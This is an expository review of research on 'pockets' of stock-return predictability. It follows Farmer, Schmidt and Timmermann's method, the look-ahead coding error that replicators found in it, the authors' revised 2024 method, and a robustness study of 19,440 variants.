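Beckmann and Schüssler (2014), in *Forecasting Equity Premia using Bayesian Dynamic Model Averaging*, relaxed several of these assumptions. They forecast monthly S&P 500 returns using twelve predictors and data from 1927 to 2012. As in dynamic model averaging, the model weights could discount past data, but the rate of discounting could change over time. They also allowed the volatility of returns to change, which Dangl and Halling held constant. Dangl and Halling's approach is a special case of theirs, so the data could have favoured it.

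Beckmann and Schüssler found economic predictors useful "only within very limited periods", and no predictor was particularly important for a long time. Coefficients that changed did so gradually. Accurate forecasts and profitable ones were often not the same, and modelling volatility improved the investor's results. More flexible methods produced larger gains over the full evaluation period, but these gains came mostly from 1973–75 and 2008–09.

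This is closer to what Koop and Korobilis describe than to anything in Dangl and Halling. The difference probably comes partly from the weights, since a method that discounts older data can drop a predictor once it stops helping, and partly from the variables, since the cross-sectional premium data ended in 2002. It also matches Welch and Goyal's graphs, where much of the success came from the 1973–75 recession. A second episode in 2008–09 makes luck a less likely explanation, but two crises in 86 years are too few to show whether a forecaster could recognise the next pocket while it lasts.

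## The pocket-detection method of Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann

Farmer and colleagues designed a rule for recognising pockets in US stock returns while they last. The rule tracks how well a predictive regression has forecast returns over the past year and uses the regression only while its recent forecasts beat the prevailing mean. In the results they first reported, a coding error caused the step that identifies pockets to use data from after the date in question, so every result that depends on this step overstates what an investor could have achieved at the time.

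The figures here come from the November 2021 draft of the article, which Farmer and colleagues published in 2023. The draft seems to match the published version. In their 2024 comment, they quote correlations between pockets from the published article, and these are identical to the draft's. Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil in the Details*, worked from the journal's replication files and describe the same formulas, windows, predictors and sample as the draft.

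### From a return forecast to a pocket

The procedure repeats four steps every trading day:

1. Regress the market's excess return (its return minus that on Treasury bills) on one predictor, using the past two and a half years of data. This gives a coefficient and a forecast of the next day's return.
2. When the return comes in, compute the squared error difference between the prevailing mean and the regression.
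3. Regress the past year's squared error differences on a constant and a time trend, and take the fitted value for the latest day.
4. If the fitted value is positive, the market is in a pocket, and the regression supplies the next forecast. Otherwise, use the prevailing mean.

In symbols:

β̂ₜ = Σ wₛxₛrₛ₊₁ / Σ wₛxₛ² and r̂ₜ₊₁ = β̂ₜxₜ

SEDₜ = (rₜ − r̄ₜ)² − (rₜ − r̂ₜ)²

SEDₜ = γ₀ + γ₁t + vₜ

The market is in a pocket on day t + 1 if γ̂₀ + γ̂₁t > 0.

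Here r is the excess return and x is the predictor, both expressed as deviations from their averages. The prevailing mean is r̄, and v is an error term. The weights w come from the one-sided kernel, and the regression in step 3 uses weights that decline in the same way over one year.

Farmer and his co-authors included the trend because they expected a regression's advantage to build up at the start of a pocket and fade towards its end. The trend makes the rule react quickly by giving the newest day about five times the weight it would have in a plain one-year average. A regression's success more than about six and a half months ago makes the rule less likely to detect a pocket, because it tilts the trend downwards.

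The rule has no significance test, because standard errors from a one-sided window are imprecise, and no minimum pocket length, because waiting for confirmation would delay detection. Farmer and colleagues accept that this will cause some false alarms. As a safeguard, a large coefficient opens a pocket only if the regression has estimated it well enough to forecast better than the prevailing mean.

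#### A numerical illustration

Suppose the prevailing mean forecasts a return of 0.03% for tomorrow and the regression forecasts −0.05%. If the market falls by 0.90%, the squared errors are 0.93² = 0.865 and 0.85² = 0.723, so the squared error difference is +0.14. If the market rises by 0.90%, the difference is −0.15.

Both numbers are far larger than the regression's true advantage. Even if −0.05% is exactly the right forecast, the squared error difference averages only 0.08² = 0.0064. If daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%, the standard deviation of this difference is about 0.16, or 25 times its average.

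This noise remains even with a year of data. If the two forecasts stay 0.08 percentage points apart all year, the fitted value in step 3 has a standard error of about 0.021, more than three times the advantage it is meant to detect. The rule would then signal a pocket on about 62% of days if the regression were exactly right, and on about 38% of days if the prevailing mean were exactly right. This example favors the method, because a gap of that size implies a daily R² of about 0.6%, and three of the four predictors had a lower R² even on their pocket days.

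### Measuring the strength of a pocket

A long pocket with weak predictability may be as useful to an investor as a short one with strong predictability. To compare them, Farmer and his co-authors first compute a local R² for each day, again giving recent days more weight:

R²ₜ = 1 − Σ wₛ(rₛ − r̂ₛ)² / Σ wₛ(rₛ − r̄ₛ)²

This is the share by which the regression's recent squared errors fall short of the prevailing mean's, and it is negative if the regression did worse. The integral R² of a pocket is the sum of the daily values:

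IR² = Σ R²ₜ over all days t in the pocket

A pocket lasting one year (253 trading days) with an average local R² of 0.4% has an integral R² of about one, as does a pocket half as long with an average of 0.8%.

### The pockets in 90 years of daily data

Most studies of stock returns use monthly, quarterly or annual data. Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann used daily data because coefficients that change quickly could produce pockets that don't show up in monthly data. They tried to predict the return on the whole US stock market with four variables, one at a time: the dividend–price ratio, the three-month Treasury bill rate, the term spread and the realised variance over the previous 60 days. All the series end in 2016.

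| Predictor | Data from | Pockets | Average length (trading days) | Longest | Share of days in pockets | Average integral R² | Pockets that passed the bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend–price ratio | 1926 | 18 | 194 | 610 | 15% | 1.51 | 8 |
| Treasury bill rate | 1954 | 12 | 292 | 672 | 24% | 3.70 | 9 |
| Term spread | 1962 | 7 | 259 | 501 | 15% | 2.92 | 5 |
| Realised variance | 1927 | 16 | 303 | 1,302 | 22% | 2.77 | 12 |

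The average pocket lasted nine to 14 months. The longest, for realised variance, lasted about five years around the Korean War, and the dividend–price ratio also had one of its longest pockets then. The Treasury bill rate had three pockets of at least two years: around 1970, after the oil price shocks of the early 1970s, and around the Federal Reserve's experiment with controlling the money supply in 1979–81. The second overlaps with the recession that produced most of the predictors' success in Welch and Goyal's graphs.

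Different predictors often had pockets at different times. The correlations between their pocket indicators, which equal one on pocket days and zero otherwise, ranged from −0.02 to 0.59.

In a regression with a constant coefficient on all days, the term spread had an R² of 0.041%. The R² was 1.47% on its pocket days and about zero on the remaining days. The R² was also higher on pocket days for the Treasury bill rate (0.37%) and the dividend–price ratio (0.18%). For realised variance, the R² on pocket days was slightly negative after an adjustment for the number of coefficients, although its pockets had a high integral R². This is probably because the effect of realised variance differed between pockets, so a single coefficient for all of them explained nothing.

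### How often would chance produce such pockets?

To see which pockets chance could explain, Farmer and his co-authors used a bootstrap, a method that builds artificial data by reshuffling real data:

1. They fitted a predictive regression with a constant coefficient to the whole sample, and a second equation in which the predictor depends on its own previous value.
2. They drew the residuals of the two equations at random, in pairs, and built an artificial history of returns and the predictor. Drawing in pairs preserves the link between shocks to returns and shocks to the predictor.
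3. They repeated this 1,000 times, ran the pocket procedure on each history and recorded the integral R² of every pocket.
4. They classed an actual pocket as significant if fewer than 5% of the artificial histories contained a pocket with an integral R² at least as high.

Comparing each actual pocket with whole simulated histories accounts for the repeated testing, because a long history has many chances to produce an impressive false pocket. Farmer and his co-authors also tried two variants that reproduce the clustering of volatility in daily returns. One drew blocks of consecutive residuals, and the other used an EGARCH model, in which today's volatility depends on yesterday's volatility and shocks.

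Of the 53 pockets, 34 were significant. The shortest ones could be due to chance, particularly for the dividend–price ratio. When Farmer and colleagues repeated the analysis with monthly returns, the procedure found a similar number of pockets at similar times, but none was significant. They attribute this to the greater statistical power of daily data, which is only partly convincing. The Treasury bill rate, for example, barely moves within most months, so 21 daily returns provide little more information about its coefficient than their monthly total.

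The coding error also affects the bootstrap. In the simulated histories, the Clark–West statistic for pocket days averaged between −0.35 and 0.81, depending on the predictor and the variant. If a two-sided window had selected the simulated pockets, these averages should have been well above zero even for a worthless predictor, because the window would have selected periods just before the forecasts succeeded by luck. The simulations therefore seem to have used a correct one-sided window. If so, the bootstrap compared actual pockets chosen with hindsight to simulated pockets chosen without it, and the count of 34 is too high.

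#### Biased coefficients

Another possible source of false pockets is the Stambaugh bias, which distorts the estimated coefficient when a predictor changes slowly and its shocks are closely related to shocks to returns. The dividend–price ratio has both features. Its deviation from its average shrinks by only 0.05% a day, and a fall in share prices both lowers returns and raises the ratio.

Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann argue in *Internet Appendix for “Pockets of Predictability”* that the bias would hide pockets instead of creating them, because a biased coefficient makes the forecasts worse. They also simulated returns and predictors whose shocks had correlations from −0.5 to −0.99. Changing the correlation made little difference to the results, and the simulations matched the actual data slightly less well when the correlation was strongest. This is good evidence that the bias is not the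 source of the pockets.

### Forecast accuracy and trading profits

The table below gives the results as first reported. The forecasts come from the regressions without further restrictions, and alphas are in per cent a year.

| Forecast | Clark–West, all days | Clark–West, pocket days | Clark–West, other days | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend–price ratio | −0.74 | 3.00 | −1.62 | 1.69 |
| Treasury bill rate | 0.68 | 3.28 | −1.58 | 3.57 |
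| Term spread | 0.15 | 3.04 | −1.52 | 3.14 |
| Realised variance | −1.49 | 2.88 | −1.77 | 2.31 |
| Average of four, prevailing mean for any predictor not in a pocket | 4.48 | 4.57 | – | 6.38 |
| Average of only the predictors in a pocket | 4.94 | 5.04 | – | 6.10 |
| Average of all four, ignoring pockets | −1.03 | 2.32 | −2.12 | 0.76 |

None of the four predictors beat the prevailing mean over all days. All four beat it on pocket days, with significance at the 1% level, and did worse than it on other days. Real pockets would produce this pattern, but useless forecasts would too if the days were sorted with hindsight, which is why the coding error matters a great deal here.

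A smaller problem is that the Clark–West test's usual thresholds are only approximate here. Clark and West designed the test for a benchmark that is a special case of the larger model, and Farmer and colleagues say in a footnote that their regression does not contain the prevailing mean as a special case.

To calculate alpha, Farmer and his co-authors simulated an investor who divides money between the stock market and Treasury bills. The investor's weight in shares is proportional to the forecast return, with a minimum of zero and a maximum of 200% of wealth. Outside pockets, the investor uses the prevailing mean. They then regressed the investor's excess return on the market's:

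investor's return = α + β × market return + ε

The constant α is the strategy's return beyond what its exposure to the market explains. The two averages that use the pocket rule had an α of more than 6% a year, with t-statistics of 6.1 and 5.7, while the average that ignores pockets had an α of 0.76%. The benefit of averaging therefore came almost entirely from knowing which predictors were in a pocket, and the coding error contaminated that information.

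Replacing negative forecasts with zero raised the alpha to 6.48% for the Treasury bill rate and to 8.53% for the average over predictors in a pocket. Farmer and his co-authors also varied the estimation window from two to three years and the one-year window from six to 18 months, controlled for strategies based on volatility and momentum, and subtracted trading costs of up to 0.1% per trade. The forecasts remained significantly better than the prevailing mean on pocket days, and the alphas mostly remained significant. The procedure also found pockets in the return gap between small and large companies and in the gap between cheap and expensive stocks. These checks were sensible, but they all used the same code to choose the pockets, so they could not reveal a mistake in it.

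In monthly data, the average forecast over predictors in a pocket had an implausibly high out-of-sample R² of 15.0%. By the rule of thumb that Welch and Goyal quote, such a forecast would be worth about 5% a month to an investor with a risk aversion of 3. An opportunity that large should have attracted far more attention than these well-known predictors did.

### Why standard models fail to produce pockets

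Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann ask whether standard models, in which the compensation for risk changes over time, could produce pockets. In their internet appendix, they prove that in a broad class of such models expected returns depend on the state of the economy through approximately constant coefficients. Pockets would therefore contradict these models if the predictors measured the state of the economy well. They acknowledge, however, that the coefficients on poorly measured predictors can appear to change even when the theory is right.

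They also simulated daily returns from four well-known models, each with a different reason for changes in the compensation for risk:

- The long-run risk model of Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron, where it changes with the volatility of economic growth.
- Campbell and Cochrane's model, where it rises as spending falls towards the level people are used to.
- A model by Nicolae Gârleanu and Stavros Panageas, where it rises when cautious investors own a larger share of total wealth.
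- Jessica Wachter's model, where it rises with the probability of a rare economic disaster.

For each model they generated a million years of daily data and drew random stretches as long as the actual sample. They ran the pocket procedure on each stretch, with the dividend–price ratio, the risk-free interest rate and realised variance as predictors. All four models matched the actual forecast accuracy over all days and outside pockets, but none came close inside pockets.

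The failure occurs because prices in these models drop immediately when the required return rises. The slightly higher returns that follow are small next to that drop, so a regression on two and a half years of data cannot measure them accurately. The compensation for risk also changes slowly, so it barely varies within such a short window.

The comparison is weaker than it first seemed, because the in-pocket accuracy that the models failed to match was overestimated. Farmer and his co-authors also allow for another rational explanation. An interest rate might combine a slow component with a faster one, so its link with expected returns would change depending on which component was moving more.

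### Sticky expectations

The explanation in the published article is that investors revise their beliefs about future dividends too slowly. In the model, dividend growth has a component z that changes gradually:

Δdₜ₊₁ = μ + zₜ + εₜ₊₁

zₜ₊₁ = ρzₜ + uₜ₊₁

Here Δd is dividend growth, μ is its average, ρ is slightly below one, and ε and u are random shocks. Investors' estimate of z, written f, only partly adjusts to the truth each day:

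fₜ = (1 − λ)zₜ + λρfₜ₋₁

When λ = 0, investors always know z, as under rational expectations. As λ approaches one, they take longer to adjust. This could be because only a fraction 1 − λ of investors update their beliefs each day, or because all of them update but from noisy information.

Farmer and his co-authors set λ at 0.3 a quarter, or about 0.981 a day, based on a study of economic surveys by Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko (2015). If good news raises z, investors take in about 2% of the news on the first day, half of it after about 36 trading days and 70% after a quarter.

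Until investors catch up, returns are forecastable for two reasons. Dividends tend to come in higher than they expected, and share prices rise as they revise their estimates. With the values that Farmer and his co-authors chose, the second effect is about six times as large as the first. Expected returns are then

expected excess return = compensation for risk + m × (zₜ − fₜ)

where m is a positive constant that combines the two effects. The gap z − f depends mostly on news from recent months, so recent price rises tend to continue for a while. The regression can pick this up because changes in predictors such as the dividend–price ratio also reflect how investors have been revising their beliefs. In the simulations, pockets tended to occur two or three months after the gap had been large, while the compensation for risk was almost uncorrelated with them.

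Inside pockets, forecasts on data from this model were significantly more accurate than the prevailing mean and earned positive alphas. When Farmer and his co-authors set λ to zero, the gains disappeared and the alphas turned negative. They took λ from outside evidence and did not adjust it to produce pockets, so this is a fair test of whether the mechanism can work. The fit was imperfect, since forecasts over all days were somewhat more accurate in the model than in the actual data.

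The model requires little mispricing. The variance of the gap between the actual price–dividend ratio and its correct value is only about 1% of the variance of the ratio. Prices are close to right over the long run, yet daily and monthly returns can be forecast for a time.

The main objection to the model is that other investors should notice the slow investors' errors and trade on them. The model assumes that prices reflect only the slow investors' beliefs, and that nobody trades on signals such as the kernel regression. Farmer and his co-authors reply that faster investors would have to bear the risk of the whole market to exploit the errors, so some predictability would probably survive, though they do not model this. They also argue that investors would never learn enough to eliminate the pattern, because the sequence of recent shocks is never quite the same twice. If that is right, pockets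 should appear about as often now as in the past. Most of the term spread's pockets fell in the mid-1970s and early 1980s, which fits this argument no better than it fits Timmermann's idea that investors trade such patterns away.

#### Evidence from professional forecasters

If investors are slow to absorb news, their forecasts should be wrong in a predictable direction. To test this, Farmer and colleagues correlated their own return forecasts with forecast errors from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly US survey. The errors were for GDP growth, industrial production and unemployment, averaged over the current quarter and the next four. Respondents reply around the middle of the quarter, so they used only return forecasts from the quarter's first month, which respondents could have seen.

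When the regressions forecast high returns, GDP and industrial production later grew faster than survey forecasters had expected, and unemployment was lower than they had expected. The correlations between the return forecasts and the survey errors had the expected signs for every version of the method. With the Treasury bill rate as the predictor, the correlation was about 0.5 in absolute value. Using survey errors from one quarter later weakened the correlations but did not change their signs.

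This supports the idea that professional forecasters underreact to news. It is less conclusive about the stock market, because the survey does not cover dividends. The return forecasts also switch to the prevailing mean outside pockets. The faulty code used later returns to choose the pockets, and later returns respond to economic surprises, so part of the correlation may come from the error.

### The earlier explanation: incomplete learning

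The 2017 and 2018 drafts explained pockets differently. According to the 2017 abstract, investors learning about the process behind company cash flows could create apparent predictability even when expected returns are constant. Farmer and colleagues developed this idea in 2018 by letting expected dividend growth and its link with predictors such as the Treasury bill rate switch between hidden regimes, for example when monetary policy changes. Investors must infer the current regime from the data.

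Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann simulated returns with a constant compensation for risk. The simulations produced the long pockets found in the actual data when investors had to infer the regime, but not when they could observe it. For example, when the economy enters a regime in which high interest rates signal lower dividend growth, investors recognise this only gradually, so prices keep falling while rates are high. An economist looking back sees that interest rates predicted returns during those months, although investors had made reasonable use of what they knew.

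If pockets come from incomplete learning, the pattern is visible only in retrospect, and a trading rule should not earn alpha on average. Under sticky expectations, investors react too slowly even to news they could have used, so a forecaster can profit while the pocket lasts.

Farmer and colleagues replaced their earlier explanation, incomplete learning, after their evidence changed. The 2018 analysis was mainly in-sample. It found eight pockets for the Treasury bill rate, which covered 11% of the sample, about twice what chance alone would produce at the 5% level. Its real-time forecasts were only marginally more accurate than the prevailing mean inside pockets and significantly worse outside them. By 2021, Farmer and colleagues reported strong real-time results and alphas above 6%, which incomplete learning could not explain. If those real-time gains came mainly from the coding error,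 the case for replacing incomplete learning is also weaker.

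## The coding error, the corrected method and 19,440 variants of it

Nusret Cakici, Christian Fieberg, Tobias Neumaier, Thorsten Poddig and Adam Zaremba found the error in the code that accompanies the pockets article on the *Journal of Finance* website. The code used later data to identify pockets. They circulated their finding as a working paper in January 2024, and the journal published it in August 2025 as *Pockets of Predictability: A Replication*.

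### How future data entered the classification

Farmer and colleagues acknowledged the error in their 2024 reply and explained how it arose. An early version of their analysis used two-sided windows. When they compiled the program's main subroutines to make it faster, they mistakenly gave an old two-sided routine a name that suggested it was one-sided. The main program then used newer, one-sided routines to forecast returns but the old two-sided routine to regress the squared error differences on time, the step that identifies pockets.

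The replicators write that future information leaked into "the forecasting model", while Farmer and colleagues say that it leaked only into the classification of pockets. They differ partly over what counts as the forecast. The regression's forecasts used only past data, but an investor following the method would switch between the regression and the prevailing mean, and the code used future data to set the switching dates.

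The published numbers support Farmer and colleagues' account of the regressions themselves. The four predictors did not beat the prevailing mean over all days, and regressions with access to future returns should have done better.

A leak in the classification alone can still make a worthless predictor look good. The code marks a day as part of a pocket if the predictor's average squared error difference, after the Clark–West correction, is positive over the 253 trading days centred on that day. If a worthless predictor's differences are independent from day to day, each day's value has a correlation of 1/√253, or about 0.06, with the average that includes it. The differences on marked days would therefore average about 0.05 standard deviations above zero. Over some 7,900 marked days, half of the Treasury bill rate's sample, this would produce a Clark–West statistic of about 4.5. The figure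 would be lower for actual returns, which are much more volatile in some years than in others. But the four predictors' reported statistics on pocket days were only 2.88 to 3.28, so hindsight could plausibly account for all of their apparent success.

Cakici and colleagues later described a second, smaller leak in the published method. The simulated investor's holdings depend on a constant that adjusts for the volatility of returns, and Farmer and his co-authors estimated that constant on the whole sample. This affects the trading results but not the measures of forecast accuracy.

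Look-ahead bias has also affected other well-known results in finance. *Pockets of Replicability*, a blog post by Systematically Biased, describes a case in corporate bonds. Alexander Dickerson, Philippe Mueller and Cesare Robotti found in 2023 that two widely used series of bond returns were misdated for most of the sample, so the return listed for one month was really the next month's. In both cases, other researchers found the mistake because they had access to the original code or data.

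### What remained after the correction

With a one-sided window, the rule finds many more pockets, most of them very short and some lasting a single day. Farmer and colleagues acknowledge that the correction substantially weakens, and often eliminates, the evidence that forecasts inside pockets beat the prevailing mean. This is clearest in the Clark–West test and the Diebold–Mariano test, which compares two forecasts' errors without correcting for estimation noise. The trading results weaken less.

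The one-sided rule is noisier because the newest day in its window is the date of interest and so enters with the largest weight, about 2% of the total when the regression includes a time trend. In a two-sided window, a new day enters at the far edge with almost no weight, so the average changes slowly. If the regression and the prevailing mean differ by 0.08 percentage points and the market moves by 5% in a day, that day shifts the one-sided rule's fitted value by about 0.016, three quarters of its standard error, which is enough to open or close a pocket.

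The regression's forecasts were also large and volatile during many of these brief pockets. The original code used hindsight, which kept such forecasts, including some of the method's worst, out of the results for pocket days.

The replicators conclude that the correction invalidates most of the original study's findings and that pockets, if they exist, help little in forecasting the market. A press release from the University of Bremen, where two of the replicators are based, describes the corrected pockets as hardly stable and too unreliable for investment decisions (*International Research with Bremen Participants Debunks Stock Market Myths*).

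According to Farmer and colleagues, the replicators found that many of the strong results held after the correction for two other series, the return gap between small and large companies and the return gap between cheap and expensive stocks. The replicators' conclusion is therefore mainly about the market as a whole.

### The 2024 reply

Farmer and colleagues argue that noisy return forecasts caused the problem and that smoothing them restores all the main conclusions. Their revised method, dated March 2024, has five steps:

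1. Limit extreme forecasts. If a forecast falls in the top or bottom 2.5% of those made so far, replace it with the value at that limit.
2. Regress the past year's returns on the past year's forecasts. The slope, λ̂, measures how closely returns followed the forecasts. If it is below zero, set it to zero, and if it is above one, set it to one.
3. Multiply the new forecast by λ̂/3.
4. Compute the squared error difference between the prevailing mean and this smaller forecast, and take a one-sided weighted average over the past year, without a time trend.
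5. Declare a pocket once the average has been positive for 21 trading days. These first 21 days do not count towards the results.

The λ̂ here is unrelated to the forgetting factor. In symbols, the new forecast is

r̂ᴳ = λ̂/(1 + g) × r̂, with g = 2

where g sets the strength of the shrinkage. If the original forecast is 0.12% and λ̂ is 0.5, the new forecast is 0.02%. Farmer and colleagues describe this as putting two thirds of the weight on zero, but that is exact only when λ̂ is one. Otherwise the forecast moves even closer to zero.

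There is a good argument for shrinking this much that does not depend on the results. Suppose a forecast consists of a true signal with variance S and an unrelated estimation error with variance N. The multiplier that minimises the squared error is S/(S + N). With the original two-and-a-half-year kernel, N is about 0.19% of the variance of daily returns. If S is 0.053%, the highest full-sample R² among the four predictors, the best multiplier is about 0.053/(0.053 + 0.19), or 0.22, which is smaller than the one third that Farmer and colleagues chose.

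Dropping the time trend is also reasonable. It reduces the standard error of the fitted value from about 0.021 to 0.011 in the example where the two forecasts stay 0.08 percentage points apart.

#### The revised results

The table compares the revised results with those first reported, which are in brackets. Alphas are in per cent a year, before trading costs.

| Predictor | Pockets | Average length (trading days) | Share of days in pockets | Pockets that passed the bootstrap | Clark–West, pocket days | Alpha |
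|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend–price ratio | 54 (18) | 132 (194) | 27% (15%) | 11 (8) | 1.25 (3.00) | 2.74 (1.69) |
| Treasury bill rate | 27 (12) | 192 (292) | 32% (24%) | 8 (9) | 2.29 (3.28) | 5.48 (3.57) |
| Term spread | 20 (7) | 192 (259) | 27% (15%) | 7 (5) | 1.85 (3.04) | 4.42 (3.14) |
| Realised variance | 51 (16) | 149 (303) | 29% (22%) | 14 (12) | 1.39 (2.88) | 3.41 (2.31) |

On pocket days, the Treasury bill rate and the term spread still beat the prevailing mean at the 5% level. Realised variance beats it only at the 10% level, and the dividend–price ratio does not beat it at either level. For all four predictors, accuracy is significantly better on pocket days than on other days.

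Of the 152 pockets, 40 (26%) passed the bootstrap, compared with 64% in the original results. The pockets that passed were longer, lasting between 70 and 829 days. Passing is strong evidence against pure chance, but an investor cannot know on day 22 whether a pocket will last long enough to pass, so the trading results also include the false pockets.

The alphas are harder to interpret, because each predictor's alpha was higher than first reported even though its forecasts on pocket days were less accurate. The strategy that averages the four predictors, using the prevailing mean for any predictor not in a pocket, had its alpha fall from 6.38% to 4.51%. The alpha of the average that ignores pockets rose from 0.76% to 2.26%, and because that strategy doesn't depend on pockets, the increase must come from the smoothing.

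#### What a forecast of zero does

One possible explanation for the higher alphas is that the method shrinks forecasts towards zero but compares them with the prevailing mean. If λ̂ is zero, the past year's forecasts were useless and the new forecast is exactly zero. The squared error difference then becomes

SED = (r − r̄)² − r² = r̄² − 2r·r̄

where r is the market's return in excess of Treasury bills and r̄ is the prevailing mean. This is positive on average whenever returns have averaged less than half the prevailing mean. With a prevailing mean of 0.03% a day, the rule will declare a pocket after a year in which shares beat Treasury bills by less than about 4%. Holdings are proportional to the forecast, so the investor then sells all shares. The predictor has played no part in this decision. The investor has simply left the stock market after a poor year.

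Several of the revised results fit this explanation. The correlations between predictors' pocket indicators rose from at most 0.59 in the original study to between 0.6 and 0.9, as expected if the pockets partly reflect the market's recent returns instead of the individual predictors. The Treasury bill rate had the highest alpha, but in a regression with a constant coefficient it explained nothing on its pocket days, with an adjusted R² of −0.009%, compared with 0.037% outside them. The term spread's R² on pocket days fell from 1.47% in the original results to 0.083%.

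The predictors may still contribute something, because a regression that holds a coefficient constant would not detect one that differs between pockets. In 1990–2016, which all four predictors cover, their alphas before costs ranged from 3.28% to 5.63%, although noise could explain much of that spread. Running the same rule with the forecast fixed at zero throughout would show directly how much of the alpha remains without the predictors. Neither Farmer and colleagues' reply nor the later study of 19,440 variants includes this test.

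#### How robust the reply is

Farmer and colleagues varied the two estimation windows and the shrinkage parameter, g. Setting g to 1 or 3 made little difference to most results. A six-month window for finding pockets weakened them considerably, and only forecasts from the Treasury bill rate still beat the prevailing mean on pocket days, at the 10% level. With an 18-month window, neither the dividend–price ratio nor realised variance was significant. They therefore recommend a window of a year or more. In monthly data, the four alphas ranged from 2.11% to 3.99%, and the forecasts on pocket days were mostly significant only at the 10% level.

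Forecasts of the return gap between small and large companies also beat the benchmark on most measures outside pockets. With the Treasury bill rate and the term spread as predictors, the Clark–West statistic was higher outside pockets than inside, which Farmer and colleagues attribute to the larger number of days outside. These results suggest that the gap was predictable fairly steadily, whereas predictability of the gap between cheap and expensive stocks was concentrated in pockets.

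The revised results also weaken the case against standard models of stock prices. All of these models can now reproduce the accuracy of the dividend–price ratio on pocket days. They still can't do so for interest rates, and none reproduces the gap in accuracy between pocket days and other days for any of the three predictors tested. The sticky-expectations model can match these results, but its simulated pockets were on average stronger than the actual ones. For the dividend–price ratio, its average Clark–West statistic on pocket days was 2.85, against 1.25 in the data.

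Farmer and colleagues revised the reply before the March 2024 version. According to Cakici and colleagues, an earlier version shrank forecasts towards the prevailing mean, and an earlier version let λ̂ range from −0.5 to 1.5. The reply does not seem to have appeared in a journal. Timmermann's curriculum vitae (2026) lists the 2023 article among the journal publications but not the reply.

### The 19,440 variants

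Cakici and colleagues then tested how much the revised method depends on its settings. *Critical Finance Review*, edited by Ivo Welch of Welch and Goyal, has accepted their study. The editor's *Forthcoming Papers* page lists a response to a different article, but none by Farmer and his co-authors to this one.

The study identifies nine choices that a researcher has to make and lists reasonable alternatives for each. Combining them gives 6 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 5 × 2 = 19,440 versions of the method.

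| Choice | Setting of Farmer and colleagues | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Share of extreme forecasts limited | 2.5% | 2%, 1.5%, 1%, 0.5%, none |
| Strength of shrinkage, g | 2 | 1, 3 |
| Lowest value allowed for λ̂ | 0 | −0.5, −1 |
| Highest value allowed for λ̂ | 1 | 1.5, 2 |
| Value that forecasts shrink towards | Zero | Prevailing mean |
| Window for estimating λ̂ | One year | Six months, 18 months |
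| Time trend in finding pockets | No | Yes |
| Minimum pocket length | 21 days | 0, 11, 32 or 42 days |
| Data for scaling the investor's holdings | Whole sample | Past data only |

On pocket days, most versions were not significantly more accurate than the prevailing mean at the 5% level. Accuracy on pocket days was also not much better than accuracy over all days, so finding the pockets added little. The reply's version did better than the vast majority, and for strategies that combine several predictors it ranked in the top 1% by accuracy.

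Cakici and colleagues also changed one setting at a time, leaving the other eight as in the reply. For the strategy that averages the four predictors and uses the prevailing mean for any predictor not in a pocket, the original alpha was 4.51%. Restoring the time trend reduced it to 1.65%, although Farmer and colleagues had written that leaving out the trend was "not important to our results". Shrinking towards the prevailing mean reduced the alpha to 1.05%, and not limiting extreme forecasts removed more than a third of the original alpha. Dropping the minimum pocket length reduced the alpha by only 0.3 percentage points, but the Clark–West statistic was no longer significant.

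#### Does this show overfitting?

Hardly any of the 20 such single changes improved the results. If the settings in the reply were arbitrary picks from equally good options, roughly half of the changes should have helped. Farmer and colleagues chose the settings after the original method had failed, using the same data they then used for the evaluation. Their earlier versions had used two of the less favourable settings. Researchers who try several fixes and keep the one that works tend to end up with settings that suit the past, even unintentionally.

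But the settings may also have done well because they were sensible. Limiting extreme forecasts and leaving out the trend both reduce noise, and standard forecasting theory would have supported both choices before anyone looked at the results. Some of the alternatives are clearly worse. If λ̂ can be as low as −1, for example, the method can reverse a forecast because of one year of bad luck.

The number of versions also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. All 19,440 use the same returns, so they are not independent tests, and an unusual episode such as the 1930s affects them all. The share of versions that fail depends on which options the researchers included. Half of the versions include the trend and half shrink towards the prevailing mean, so three quarters contain at least one of the two most damaging choices. A list with more options for the minimum pocket length and no option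 for the trend would have produced a much better median.

The choice of shrinkage target is the most serious problem for the reply. Farmer and colleagues defend zero as the most stable choice and say that other targets would probably need stronger shrinkage. But in their own framework, an investor with no useful predictor falls back on the prevailing mean. Shrinking towards that mean follows the same logic and removes more than three quarters of the alpha, as one would expect if much of the alpha came from selling shares after poor years.

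### The decline after 1990 and the cost of trading

Cakici and colleagues also split the sample at 1990. Before then, most of the forecasting models beat the prevailing mean significantly. From 1990 to 2016, the Clark–West statistics were about half as large and mostly insignificant. The shorter period explains part of this drop. The dividend–price ratio has data from 1926, so its sample shrinks from 63 years to 27, which would reduce the statistic by about a third even if predictability were constant. The term spread has roughly equal numbers of years on each side of 1990, so sample length can't explain a decline in its statistic. Across all versions, the median alpha from 1990 onwards was close to zero.

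Before trading costs, however, the alphas in the reply's own version were about as high after 1990 as earlier. Costs lower them substantially, particularly in the later period. The table shows these alphas in per cent a year, with each cost given as a percentage of the amount traded.

| Strategy | To 1989, no costs | To 1989, 0.10% | 1990–2016, no costs | 1990–2016, 0.05% | 1990–2016, 0.10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
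| Dividend–price ratio | 2.16 | 1.28 | 3.28 | 0.63 | −2.02 |
| Treasury bill rate | 5.84 | 3.36 | 5.63 | 3.45 | 1.27 |
| Term spread | 4.37 | 2.81 | 5.05 | 2.84 | 0.63 |
| Realised variance | 3.18 | 1.40 | 4.59 | 2.37 | 0.16 |
| Average of four, prevailing mean for any predictor not in a pocket | 4.35 | 2.13 | 4.85 | 1.84 | −1.16 |

In 1990–2016, none of the alphas is statistically significant once costs reach 0.05%. At 0.20%, all of them are negative.

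The strategies are sensitive to trading costs because they involve so much trading. For the average in the last row, a cost of 0.05% reduced the later alpha by about three percentage points. This implies that the investor traded about 60 times their wealth each year, or nearly a quarter of it every day. Up to 1989, they traded about 22 times their wealth each year. The original study reported that its alphas mostly survived costs of up to 0.1%, but its two-sided window produced longer pockets and so fewer switches.

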